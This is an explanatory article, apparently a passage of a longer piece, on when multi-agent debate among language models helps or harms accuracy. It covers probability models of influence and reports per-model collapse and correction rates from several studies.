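# Who wins when language models debate: model size, confidence and correctness

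## How do language models debate, and what counts as a collapsed verdict?

In multi-agent debate, several large language models answer the same question, exchange arguments and settle on a joint answer. A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each model instance in a debate is called an agent. Researchers began publishing on the method in 2023, hoping that models would catch one another's mistakes as people do in discussion. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate. They counted a procedure as debate if two or more agents work on the same task and can make opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single model checking its own work and one-way feedback from one model to another.

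Discussion can also spread mistakes. An agent with the right answer may drop it after reading a wrong one, and if enough agents do so, the group does worse than if it had voted at the start. The outcome might depend on the size of the models, the confidence they show, the number of agents on each side, or which side is right.

### Peer debate and judged debate

In peer debate, the agents that argue also decide the verdict. The standard protocol comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in May 2023. Each agent first answers the question without seeing any other agent's work. This is its initial answer, or round 0. The researchers' program then pastes all the other agents' responses into a new prompt and asks each agent for an updated response, in which it can keep or change its answer.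 This step repeats for a set number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer becomes the verdict.

In one of the paper's examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent started with 595 and the other with 225. After reading the correct solution, the mistaken agent fixed its count of rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. It reached 595 only after a further exchange. Agents can also reach a correct answer that none of them started with. In an arithmetic example, three agents began with 236, −214 and 210, and all ended on the correct result, 160.

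Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) debating for two rounds. They compared debate with a single agent and with a majority vote among independent answers.

| Task | Single agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.1% |

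Voting alone delivered about half of the gain over a single agent. On GSM8K and MMLU, the error ranges for voting and debate overlap, so the evidence that discussion helped is strongest for arithmetic. A vote on the initial answers has since become the usual baseline. *Debate or Vote* (2025) defines the comparison formally. Both methods apply the same voting rule to the same agents, but voting uses their answers from round 0 and debate uses their answers after the last round. Any difference in their results therefore comes from the communication in between.

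The protocol doesn't guarantee agreement, but Du and colleagues found that agents usually converged. They described the agents as relatively "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback. Agents kept their own answers longer when the prompt presented the other agents' opinions as "additional advice" than when it asked for a response based on those opinions, and these slower debates ended with better answers on GSM8K.

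Later studies vary almost every step. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents solve puzzles by assigning a role to each player. The agents discuss one player at a time, speaking in turn rather than all revising at once as Du's agents do, and a supervisor model breaks ties. Majority voting remains the most common way to settle the outcome, appearing in 46.4% of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued. Studies also number rounds differently. The diagrams of Du and colleagues label the independent answers "Round 1", while other authors start from zero, so a "three-round" debate can contain two or three exchanges.

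In judged debate, debaters defend answers, usually opposed ones, and a separate model or person picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version in 2018 in which people judge the arguments of powerful AI systems. Liang and colleagues built a variant in 2023 in which one model gives an answer, another gives an opposing one, and a moderator model manages the exchange. A debater can win by convincing only the judge, even if its opponent's answer doesn't change. In peer debate, every agent both argues and listens. The group can reach a wrong answer because one agent argues a bad case well or because the others give in too easily, and the final vote alone does not show which happened.

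### Who takes part

In same-model debate, all the agents are copies of one model. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines the copies as sharing identical parameters, the numerical values set by training, so their answers differ only because a model draws its output at random from a probability distribution. Researchers can make the answers differ more. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran three copies at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the draws are. Du and colleagues told copies to act as a professor, a doctor or a mathematician, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. Because the copies are all the same size, size cannot explain which one wins a dispute, so same-model debate is useful for studying the effects of confidence and of how many agents support an answer.

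A debate can pair different models of similar size, such as a Llama and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters each. Their training differs, so they may have learned different things and may make different mistakes. Mixed-size debate pairs models with clearly different parameter counts, such as 4 billion and 70 billion. Researchers can measure how often the larger model's answer wins only in mixed-size debates.

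Some pairings are hard to classify by model size. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 20 GSM8K problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard solved 11 alone, and the two solved 17 in debate. Neither company had published its model's parameter count, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size, and 20 problems are too few to measure the benefit of mixing models precisely.

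### Size is not accuracy

Parameter count measures how large a model is. Accuracy on a task is the share of that task's questions the model answers correctly, and general capability is a looser term for how well it performs across many kinds of task. Among models built in similar ways, larger ones tend to do better, but one model can rank above another on one of these three and below it on a different one.

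Li and colleagues gave same-model panels the 1,324 problems at the highest difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The initial majority was right on 94.9% of them for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, 87.2% for gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion, and 78.3% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Qwen therefore beat a model more than twice its size and outscored another of its own size by over 16 points. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per response against 16,384 for gpt-oss-20b, and gpt-oss-20b ran at its low reasoning-effort setting. But the effect of such settings is also a reason not to treat size as a measure of ability. On 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, moving gpt-oss-20b from low to medium effort raised its initial accuracy from 69.2% to 74.6%.

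Small models can also outperform a much larger one when their answers are combined. *SLM-MUX* (2025) combined the outputs of two small models and did better than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models didn't discuss their answers, so this result isn't evidence that debate works.

A larger model may win an argument because it is right, or because it writes more persuasively whether or not it is right. A model that is right more often will win more often even if its peers respond only to good reasons. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment has to look separately at the disagreements in which the larger model is wrong.

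### Three meanings of confidence

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its text, either as a number or through its tone. The agents in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* attach a numerical score to every initial role assignment. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. Confidence scores can also be used to weight votes. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which weighting votes by calibrated confidence worked slightly better than weighting them by the raw scores or leaving them unweighted. Some of the prompts that Li and colleagues used to challenge a model's answer express confidence through tone, ranging from "I'm not very sure" to "The answer is definitely", and even the most assertive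 of them contains no argument about the question.

At each step, a language model internally assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers with access to these values can average them over a response. Du and colleagues report that per-token perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to its own text, fell from 0.280 in round 1 to 0.203 in round 4. Perplexity as usually defined cannot go below 1, so these figures are presumably logarithms. If so, the typical token probability rose from about 76% to about 82%. They take this as a sign that debate leads models to confident answers. Another possible explanation is that text repeating what is already in the prompt is easy to predict, and by round 4 the prompt is full of other agents' solutions.

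The remaining meaning of confidence is consistency, or answer certainty. A researcher asks a model the same question many times in separate sessions and counts how often it gives the same answer. If nine runs in ten agree, the answer is fairly certain in this sense, though it may still be wrong.

When Du and colleagues asked agents directly how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, even when copies of the same model contradicted one another. Consistency, or agreement among copies, was a better guide to how agents behaved in debate. Agents were very hard to persuade when many copies gave the same answer, but changed their minds quickly when the copies differed. Du and colleagues suggest that ease of persuasion could itself be used to gauge confidence, though they give only examples of the pattern and no measured rates.

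In an ordinary peer debate, an agent receives only the text its peers write. That text may have a firm tone or include a stated confidence of 95%, but the agent doesn't get the token probabilities behind it, or how often the same peer would have answered differently, unless the researchers supply that information. If stated confidence is high for both right and wrong answers, it does little to help the agent choose between them.

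### Collapse and correction

Li and colleagues sort each question by whether the majority answer was right before the debate and whether it was right afterwards. If the majority was right both times, the debate preserved the answer. A change from right to wrong is a collapse, a change from wrong to right is a correction, and a majority that was wrong both times is unrepaired.

In the worked example, a panel of three copies of GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, debated 200 MMLU-Pro questions over three rounds. The model's extended reasoning was switched off.

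| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial majority right | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The debate reversed the verdict on 11 of the 200 questions, but accuracy barely changed, falling from 152 correct (76.0%) to 151 (75.5%), because 5 of the reversals were corrections and 6 were collapses. The change in accuracy equals corrections minus collapses, divided by the number of questions: (5 − 6) / 200, or minus half a percentage point.

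The panel lost 6 of its 152 right majorities (3.9%) and corrected 5 of its 48 wrong ones (10.4%). A wrong majority was more than twice as likely to be corrected as a right one was to be lost, but accuracy still fell because the panel started with far more right majorities than wrong ones. Debate raises accuracy only when (1 − *p*)*k* is greater than *pc*, where *p* is the share of questions on which the initial majority is right, *c* is the collapse rate among those, and *k* is the correction rate among the rest. The more accurate a panel is at the start, the higher the correction rate must be relative to the collapse rate for debate to help. For this panel, the correction rate needed to be more than about 3.2 times the collapse rate, but it was about 2.6 times.

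A net loss of one question in a single run of 200 is no evidence that debate harms GLM-4.6, and Li and colleagues class the run as a feasibility check. The run does show how much answers can change while accuracy stays nearly the same. Collapse rates also differ widely between models, so results from one panel can't be generalized to others.

A verdict collapses when the majority is right before the debate and wrong after it, whether or not the panel still disagrees. A panel that goes from two against one for the right answer to two against one for a wrong answer has therefore collapsed. If a panel with two right answers and one wrong answer ends with three right answers, it no longer disagrees, but its verdict has not collapsed. A wrong consensus is also not a collapse if the majority was wrong from the start. In the GLM-4.6 run, 43 of the 49 wrong verdicts began with a wrong majority, so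 debate failed to correct those errors but did not cause them.

The count also depends on how researchers treat ties. Three agents may give three different answers, which leaves no majority. In their main analysis, Li and colleagues broke ties alphabetically, so option A beat option C. This rule settled 321 of the 3,240 initial and final majorities in the runs they released, almost one in ten. In a follow-up, they treated ties as undecided and scored them as wrong, so a panel that went from a right majority to a tie counted as a collapse. The choice of rule can change the result. For a mixed panel of Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3-4B, debate brought no net gain on 200 questions under the alphabetical rule, but a net gain of seven when ties counted as wrong.

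## What do simple models of influence predict?

Some limits on what a debate between unequal models can achieve follow from arithmetic alone. In a hypothetical example, a large model and a small model answer questions with two options. The large model is right with probability 0.8 and the small one with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent.

| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
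|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Large model wrong | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Suppose the models keep any answer they share and settle each disagreement in favour of one side. They disagree on 44% of questions. If the large model prevails in a share *d* of those, whether or not it is right, the accuracy of the verdict is

0.48 + 0.32*d* + 0.12(1 − *d*) = 0.60 + 0.20*d*.

The pair scores 0.70 if a coin toss settles each disagreement (*d* = 0.5). If the large model always wins, the pair scores 0.80, which is the same as the large model alone and the maximum for any value of *d*.

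Debate can do better only if the outcome depends on who is right. Let the large model prevail with probability *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong. Accuracy is then 0.48 + 0.32*r* + 0.12(1 − *w*), and debate beats the large model alone only if

0.12(1 − *w*) > 0.32(1 − *r*).

The left side is the share of questions on which the small model corrects the large model's wrong answer, and the right side is the share on which it persuades the large model to abandon a correct one. If the large model abandons more than 37.5% of its correct answers in disagreements, the pair does worse than the large model alone, even if the small model wins every time it is right.

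For a large model with accuracy *a* and a small one with accuracy *b*, still with independent errors, the general formula is

accuracy = *ab* + *a*(1 − *b*)*r* + (1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *w*).

Debate beats the large model alone when (1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *w*) > *a*(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*). Equivalently, (1 − *w*)/(1 − *r*) must exceed the large model's odds of being right divided by the small model's odds. In the example those odds are 4 and 1.5, so the large model must lose the debate more than about 2.7 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. If the large model were 90% accurate and the small model stayed the same, the ratio would have to exceed 6.

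Dominance, the share of disagreements in which the other side gives way, therefore doesn't determine accuracy. In all three rows below, the large model wins 80% of disagreements.

| When the large model prevails | *r* | *w* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often, right or wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 76.0% |
| More often when right | 0.95 | 0.40 | 85.6% |
| More often when wrong | 0.725 | 1.00 | 71.2% |

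Real models also tend to make the same errors, which makes the condition harder to meet. If the accuracies stay at 0.8 and 0.6, but the small model is right alone on only 5% of questions and the large one on 25%, the required ratio rises from 2.7 to 5. Even a debate that settled every disagreement correctly would then reach only 85% accuracy, down from 92% with independent errors.

The formula leaves out some things that happen in real debates. With more than two options, both sides of a disagreement can be wrong. Agents can also reach an answer that neither of them started with, as the copies of ChatGPT did in Du and colleagues' arithmetic example.

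### Averaging opinions

The formula takes *r* and *w* as given and doesn't explain why one side prevails. One explanation comes from a classic theory of social influence, which the American statistician Morris DeGroot put in general form in 1974. Each member of a group expresses an opinion as a number, such as the probability that an answer is correct. In every round, each member replaces that number with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of the others. The weights stay fixed, and the members receive no new information.

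Suppose that in each round a firm agent gives its own view a weight of 0.9 and its peer's view a weight of 0.1, while a yielding agent uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At the start, the firm agent assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the yielding agent assigns it 0.9.

| Round | Firm agent | Yielding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.540 |
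| 3 | 0.405 | 0.480 |
| Long run | 0.420 | 0.420 |

If each agent picks the option it thinks is more likely of the two, the yielding agent starts with the right answer and switches to the wrong one in round 3. If the debate had stopped after two rounds, the agents would still have disagreed.

The long-run opinion is 0.8 times the firm agent's starting opinion plus 0.2 times the yielding agent's. An agent's influence equals the share its peer takes from it, divided by the sum of the shares that both agents take, so the firm agent's influence is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the two agents swap starting opinions, the same weights give 0.78 and both end up right. The agent that resists more has more influence in either case, because the weights don't depend on which agent is right.

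An agent's influence depends only on how resistant it is relative to the others. Agents that keep 0.99 and 0.96 of their views also have influences of 0.8 and 0.2, though they take longer to converge. A model that changes its views less than its peers do would therefore dominate, whether it is large or small. In large groups that begin with independent, noisy opinions, averaging leads to an accurate consensus only if the most influential member's influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

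Researchers can't tell from a single pair whether the agent that yields gives in to anyone (high susceptibility) or its peer argues well (high persuasiveness). They have to test the same model with several partners.

### Counting answers

DeGroot's agents see one another's probabilities, while agents in a peer debate normally see only answers and the reasoning behind them. *Debate or Vote* models this situation more closely. Each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer. To respond, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution defined by its weights, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Over many draws, the chance of each answer equals its weight divided by the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every response that gave that answer, including its own.

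*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* compares debate to a Pólya urn, from which a person draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws affect later ones, so the urn can drift far towards one colour, and chance determines which.

An example with three copies of one model illustrates why expected correctness stays the same. Each copy starts with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. After one round, every copy has read the same three answers.

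| Correct answers among the three | Probability | New chance that each copy is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |

The new values, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.6. A process like this is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value.

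To prove this in general, let an agent's weights sum to *S* and let *p* be its chance of giving the correct answer, so that the correct answer has a weight of *Sp*. The agent reads *n* responses and can expect *np* of them to be correct, provided that the agents it reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. Its expected new chance is then (*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p*. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition in every round, because they start with the same weights and make the same additions.

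The theorem concerns the accuracy of each agent, not of the group's vote. In the example, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time on the initial answers and 64.2% after one round of debate, even though each copy is still right 60% of the time on average. The copies have now read the same answers, so their errors overlap more and voting fixes fewer of them. The vote changes from right to wrong (a collapse) on about 17.0% of questions and from wrong to right (a correction) on about 16.4%, so the two nearly cancel, as in the GLM-4.6 run.

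Voting can improve accuracy in this theory because independent errors partly cancel. A companion theorem in *Debate or Vote* shows that if the correct answer is the single most likely one, the probability that a vote picks it approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. For *N* agents that are each right with probability *p* above one half, the paper proves that the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²). This bound is loose for small groups. For five agents with *p* = 0.6, it guarantees only about a 10% chance of success, while the exact figure is 68.3%. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding agents makes the vote more likely to pick it.

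In the most direct test of the martingale property, the researchers ran the next round of a debate five times from the same state and compared the average accuracy after the round with the accuracy before it. The debaters were copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, answering questions on formal logic. Over three rounds, the two figures never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points.

A longer series fits less well. The paper describes mean agent accuracy over five rounds as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy on medical questions was 80.2% in both the first and last rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series also appears to begin after the first exchange, since the paper numbers independent answers as round 0. Qwen averaged 81.4% on arithmetic in independent runs but 54.0% in round 1 of debate. If those figures are comparable, the largest change was a drop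 in accuracy during the first exchange, which the series leaves out.

### Majorities and shared misconceptions

In the counting theory, each response adds the same amount to an answer's weight. Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* instead treats responses as evidence whose effects multiply. It assumes that a language model infers an underlying idea, called a latent concept, from the question and its peers' responses, then writes an answer based on that concept. For a multiplication problem, the concept might be how multiplication works. Once the model has settled on a concept, the exact wording of the question and responses has no further effect on its answer.

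Under this assumption, the probability that a model gives a response *z* is proportional to a sum over all concepts *θ*:

Σ P(*z* | *θ*) · P(question | *θ*) · P(*θ*) · P(response 1 | *θ*) · … · P(response *n* | *θ*).

The first three factors describe what the model would do alone. Each remaining factor measures how well one response fits the concept, as judged by the model that reads it. Estornell and Liu call these remaining factors, multiplied together, the skew that other agents cause.

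Suppose a model working alone favours the correct concept by 4 to 1, and each wrong response seems twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the correct one. One wrong response cuts the odds to 2 to 1, two make them even, and three reverse them to 1 to 2. Three wrong responses therefore lower the probability of the correct concept from 80% to 33%. This calculation counts each response as separate evidence, even if the responses come from copies that made the same mistake for the same reason.

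Estornell and Liu prove a theorem about such majorities. As the number of responses favouring one concept grows while the other responses stay fixed, that concept alone comes to determine what the model writes next, and the minority's arguments and the question lose their influence. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't imply that two agents will always sway a third. The number of responses needed depends on how strongly each one points to its concept and how firmly the listener favoured another. In their experiments, models repeated an answer more often as more of the responses they read contained it.

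Under a related theorem about same-model debate, the probability that the copies' most likely concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1 as the number of copies grows, so further rounds change little. The counting theory also predicts less movement in larger groups, but for a different reason. A large sample of answers almost exactly matches the probabilities the copies had before the round. The standard deviation of the change in one round is about 0.11 in the three-copy example and would be about 0.05 with 100 copies.

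The theories differ on what happens to a small majority. If answers add to a count, chance in the first round can push the group either way, and the group abandons a correct majority answer about as often as it corrects a wrong one. If responses multiply as evidence, a large enough majority becomes entrenched, whether its answer is right or wrong.

A wrong majority is most likely when models share a misconception. Formally, a model has a misconception about the true concept if it rates some wrong concept as a better explanation for more than half of the questions that the true concept generates. Estornell and Liu prove that the agents' expected accuracy after the final round falls as more of them share the same misconception.

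Estornell and Liu illustrate this with a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads". The models correctly connected the song with West Virginia, but all of them treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, so they answered incorrectly and none could correct the others. Estornell and Liu argue that adding more models is unlikely to solve the problem, because models learn from similar data and may pick up the same false belief.

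The misconception theorem compares debates with more misled agents to debates with fewer. It doesn't compare debate with voting, which would also become less accurate as the misconception spread. It therefore explains why debate might fail to fix an error, but not why a group would lose a correct majority.

### When the debaters differ in size or confidence

The condition behind the martingale result fails when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose the large model from the earlier example, which is right with probability 0.8, and the small one, at 0.6, each have a total weight of 10. After each reads both initial answers, the large model's expected accuracy falls to 0.783 and the small model's rises to 0.617. Over further rounds, both approach 0.70, the accuracy they would get by settling their disagreements with a coin toss. An appendix to *Debate or Vote* proves more generally that the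 group's pooled belief remains a martingale if all the agents read one another and have equal total weights, so in this example the better model loses as much expected accuracy as the weaker one gains.

Equal total weights are a strong assumption for models of different sizes. The larger an agent's total, the less new answers move it. If the large model's total is 40 and the small model's is 10, the large model barely moves and the pair's mean accuracy rises from 0.700 to 0.706 after one round. If the totals are swapped, the mean falls to 0.694. As with DeGroot's averaging, an agent that moves less helps the group only if it is the more accurate one.

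The total weight is also distinct from answer certainty. Agents with weights of 8 to 2 and 32 to 8 both answer correctly in 80% of independent runs. After they read two wrong answers, the lighter agent's chance of being right drops to 67%, and the heavier agent's to only 76%. Asking each model the same question repeatedly would not reveal this difference, so answer certainty can't be used to measure susceptibility.

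Confidence can change how much each response counts. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* adds the speaker's stated confidence instead of 1 for each response. The paper shows that expected accuracy then rises from round to round if confidence is higher on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. Suppose that copies are right 60% of the time and report a confidence of 8 out of 10 when right and 4 when wrong. Correct answers then carry 75% of the expected confidence, so expected accuracy rises. If the copies report 9 in both cases, correct answers carry 60% and expected accuracy stays the same. If they report 6 when right and 9 when wrong, correct answers carry 50% and expected accuracy falls.

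The proof that accuracy rises has a gap because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so the result is safer to read as an approximation. The proof also still assumes identical agents that all read one another. If the models differ, one might report a confidence of 9 out of 10 for nearly everything while another reports 6, and the first would gain influence through its habit of reporting high confidence.

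The pattern of communication matters even among copies of the same model. *Debate or Vote* gives the example of four agents in a ring, where each sees only its own answer and those of its two neighbours. If only one agent starts with the right answer, its neighbours see that answer in the first exchange and become more likely to be right than the agent opposite, which sees only wrong answers. The opposite agent's expected accuracy then rises in the next round, when it sees the neighbours' revised answers. The theory also assumes that all agents revise at once. If they speak in turn, early speakers can have more influence.

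The counting theory ignores the quality of an argument, so a careful proof and a bare guess each add 1. Estornell and Liu's theory can represent the difference, because a sound solution may fit the correct concept much better than it fits any wrong concept. That would make the large model more likely to change its answer when it is wrong than when it is right, as the accuracy formula requires. But the strength of the evidence depends on the model reading it, and a model that can't follow the solution may find a fluent mistake just as convincing.

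## What happens when copies of one model debate?

Li and colleagues recorded thousands of same-model debates, enough to test the counting theory's prediction that collapses and corrections nearly cancel.

In one study, three copies of the same model, running at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, debate multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds. Under the prompt, a copy may switch answers if it finds a "genuine logical error" in its own reasoning, and must otherwise defend its position. The main count covers 6,925 debates across six models.

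| Model | Debates | Collapses (share of right majorities) | Corrections (share of wrong majorities) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 (8.5%) | 98 (9.9%) | +0.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 (10.2%) | 174 (16.3%) | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 (5.1%) | 461 (39.0%) | +19.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 (5.4%) | 71 (49.3%) | +34.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 200 | 1 (0.7%) | 10 (17.5%) | +4.5 points |
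| Gemini 3-flash | 200 | 1 (0.6%) | 2 (6.7%) | +0.5 points |

The panels corrected 816 wrong majorities and lost 253 right ones. Llama-3.1-8B came close to the balance that the counting theory predicts, but Qwen3-4B corrected more than nine wrong majorities for every right one it lost, which a random process would not produce. Qwen3-8B had the largest gain, 34 points, but some of it may reflect an unusually weak start. Its initial majority was right on only 28% of its questions, while in a later run on 188 unstable questions the same model's initial answer was right 59.8% of the time.

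### Collapse rates by model family

Li and colleagues also compared 14 models from seven families, including the six Qwen models above. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost none of its right majorities. The average loss was 0.3% for two Google models and 1.5% for two OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.15%, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.46% and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini lost 10.24%. The Qwen models' losses ranged from 5.11% to 47.56%.

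The highest Qwen rates are mostly an artefact of responses being cut off. Four of the models ran with "thinking" on, so they wrote out extended reasoning before answering, but they apparently had only 1,024 tokens per response. Most responses ended before the final answer, so the scoring program used the last option letter it found. The researchers then reran the four models with thinking off.

| Model | Collapse rate, truncated responses | Collapse rate, thinking off |
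|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 41.0% (32 of 78) | 6.5% (10 of 154) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% (39 of 82) | 2.5% (4 of 158) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.0% (28 of 127) | 2.4% (4 of 166) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 29.7% (30 of 101) | 2.4% (4 of 164) |

With the reruns substituted, the Qwen average falls from about 25% to about 4%, below both Llama and Phi.

The low rates are also uncertain. Sonnet 4.5 lost 2 of 93 right majorities, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 7.5% just overlaps Llama's. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had its reasoning mode on, went from 0% on MMLU-Pro to 9.0% on GPQA, where it lost 10 of 111 right majorities. The researchers also chose a different set of MMLU-Pro questions for each model, made up of ones on which it had readily changed its answer when challenged, so collapse is probably rarer on a random sample.

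### When collapses begin

A collapse begins in the first round in which a correct majority becomes wrong. The 6,925 debates had 253 collapses, of which 149 (58.9%) began in round 1, 47 (18.6%) in round 2 and 57 (22.5%) in round 3. Llama, Phi and Qwen3-4B account for 248 of the 253, so the pattern mostly reflects these three small models. Among them, the share of collapses that began in round 1 ranged from half for Llama to 70% for Qwen3-4B.

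Copies can be expected to change their answers early, because each copy first sees another answer in the first exchange, and later exchanges mostly repeat what is already in the prompt. Helpful changes also come early, with nine of GPT-5.4-mini's ten corrections happening in round 1. An early change of majority therefore doesn't prove that a debate is going wrong.

Disagreement at the start is a better warning that a debate will go wrong. Li and colleagues examined 1,365 debates from nine models, all of which began with a majority for the right answer. When a randomly chosen debate that lost that majority was compared with one that kept it, the one that lost it had more initial disagreement about 88% of the time. In a panel of three, a two-to-one majority is lost if one debater in it changes its answer, whereas two must change if the panel starts out unanimous.

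### Equal revision, unequal collapse

Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers in debate at nearly the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but Llama's collapse rate was about four times as high. The revision rate counts every change of answer, including those from wrong to right and from one wrong option to another, while only changes from right to wrong can cause a collapse.

A separate test by Li and colleagues gives some indication of whether models switch toward right or wrong answers. They had a model answer alone, then gave it a counterargument and asked it to answer again. Llama gave up right answers in 76% of these trials and Sonnet in 39%. When the initial answer was wrong, Llama corrected it 13% of the time and Sonnet 16%.

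Majority voting magnifies differences in how often agents abandon correct answers. Suppose that three agents all start with the correct answer and each abandons it independently with probability *a*. The chance that at least two do so, leaving the correct answer without a majority, is 3*a*² − 2*a*³. Doubling *a* from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly quadruples this chance, from 2.8% to 10.4%. Real copies of a model read the same text and tend to change their answers together, so the formula illustrates the effect but doesn't predict any model's rate.

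Panels that start out more accurate also have fewer narrow majorities. Sonnet's panels began with a correct majority on 77.5% of questions and Llama's on 50.7%. If each copy were right at those rates and erred independently, about 53% of Sonnet's correct majorities would be unanimous, and about 26% of Llama's. Copies of one model share errors, so the true shares are higher for both.

Across the seven families, initial accuracy and collapse have a rank correlation of −0.82, where −1 would mean that a more accurate family always collapses less. The rate at which a model changes its answer under challenge has a slightly stronger correlation with collapse, at +0.89. Adjusting for accuracy lowers that correlation to 0.77, which could plausibly be due to chance with only seven families (*p* = 0.088). The truncated Qwen runs make the link between accuracy and collapse look stronger, because missing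 answers both lowered the initial score and raised the collapse count. Qwen3.5-4B had 78 right majorities in the truncated run and 154 in the rerun.

Initial accuracy is a useful first guess at a model's risk of collapse, but some models don't fit the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not among the 14, began with a right majority on 82.2% of its questions but lost that majority on 46 of those 411 (11.2%). Gemini 3-flash began with a right majority on 85.0% and lost it on 1 of 170. Qwen3-4B was initially less accurate than Llama-3.1-8B but collapsed less often.

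### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering might be harder to mislead. In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues gave such models a much higher token limit, at least 16,384 per response. Ties count as wrong in these runs.

| Model on MMLU-Pro | Initial accuracy | Collapses | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 18 of 656 (2.7%) | 16 of 317 (5.0%) |
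| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 15 of 716 (2.1%) | 17 of 264 (6.4%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.7% | 24 of 737 (3.3%) | 17 of 241 (7.1%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 9 of 754 (1.2%) | 7 of 212 (3.3%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2% | 87 of 472 (18.4%) | 42 of 344 (12.2%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 69.2% | 43 of 1,384 (3.1%) | 78 of 488 (16.0%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 74.6% | 33 of 1,491 (2.2%) | 49 of 402 (12.2%) |

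Debate still overturned some initially correct majorities in every model. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b corrected fewer wrong majorities and lost fewer correct ones, as it had fewer errors left to correct and fewer wrong arguments to spread. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost twice as many correct verdicts as it gained by correcting wrong ones, yet its accuracy stayed at 47.2% because 45 of its 184 initial ties became correct verdicts. On the hardest level of MATH, three of the four models tested lost less than 1% of their correct majorities, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 72 of 1,037 (6.9%).

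The four Qwen3 models allow a rough comparison by size within one family. Initial accuracy rises steadily from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the collapse rate does not fall steadily. It is highest for the 14-billion-parameter model and lowest for the 32-billion-parameter model, based on counts of 24 and 9 respectively.

### Peers or a second attempt?

An agent in a debate may change its answer because it sees its peers' answers or because it gets another attempt at the question. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues added a control called private revision, in which each agent receives the debate prompt with only its own previous response. Debate and private revision start from the same saved initial answers and use the same number of model calls, so they differ only in what the agents read.

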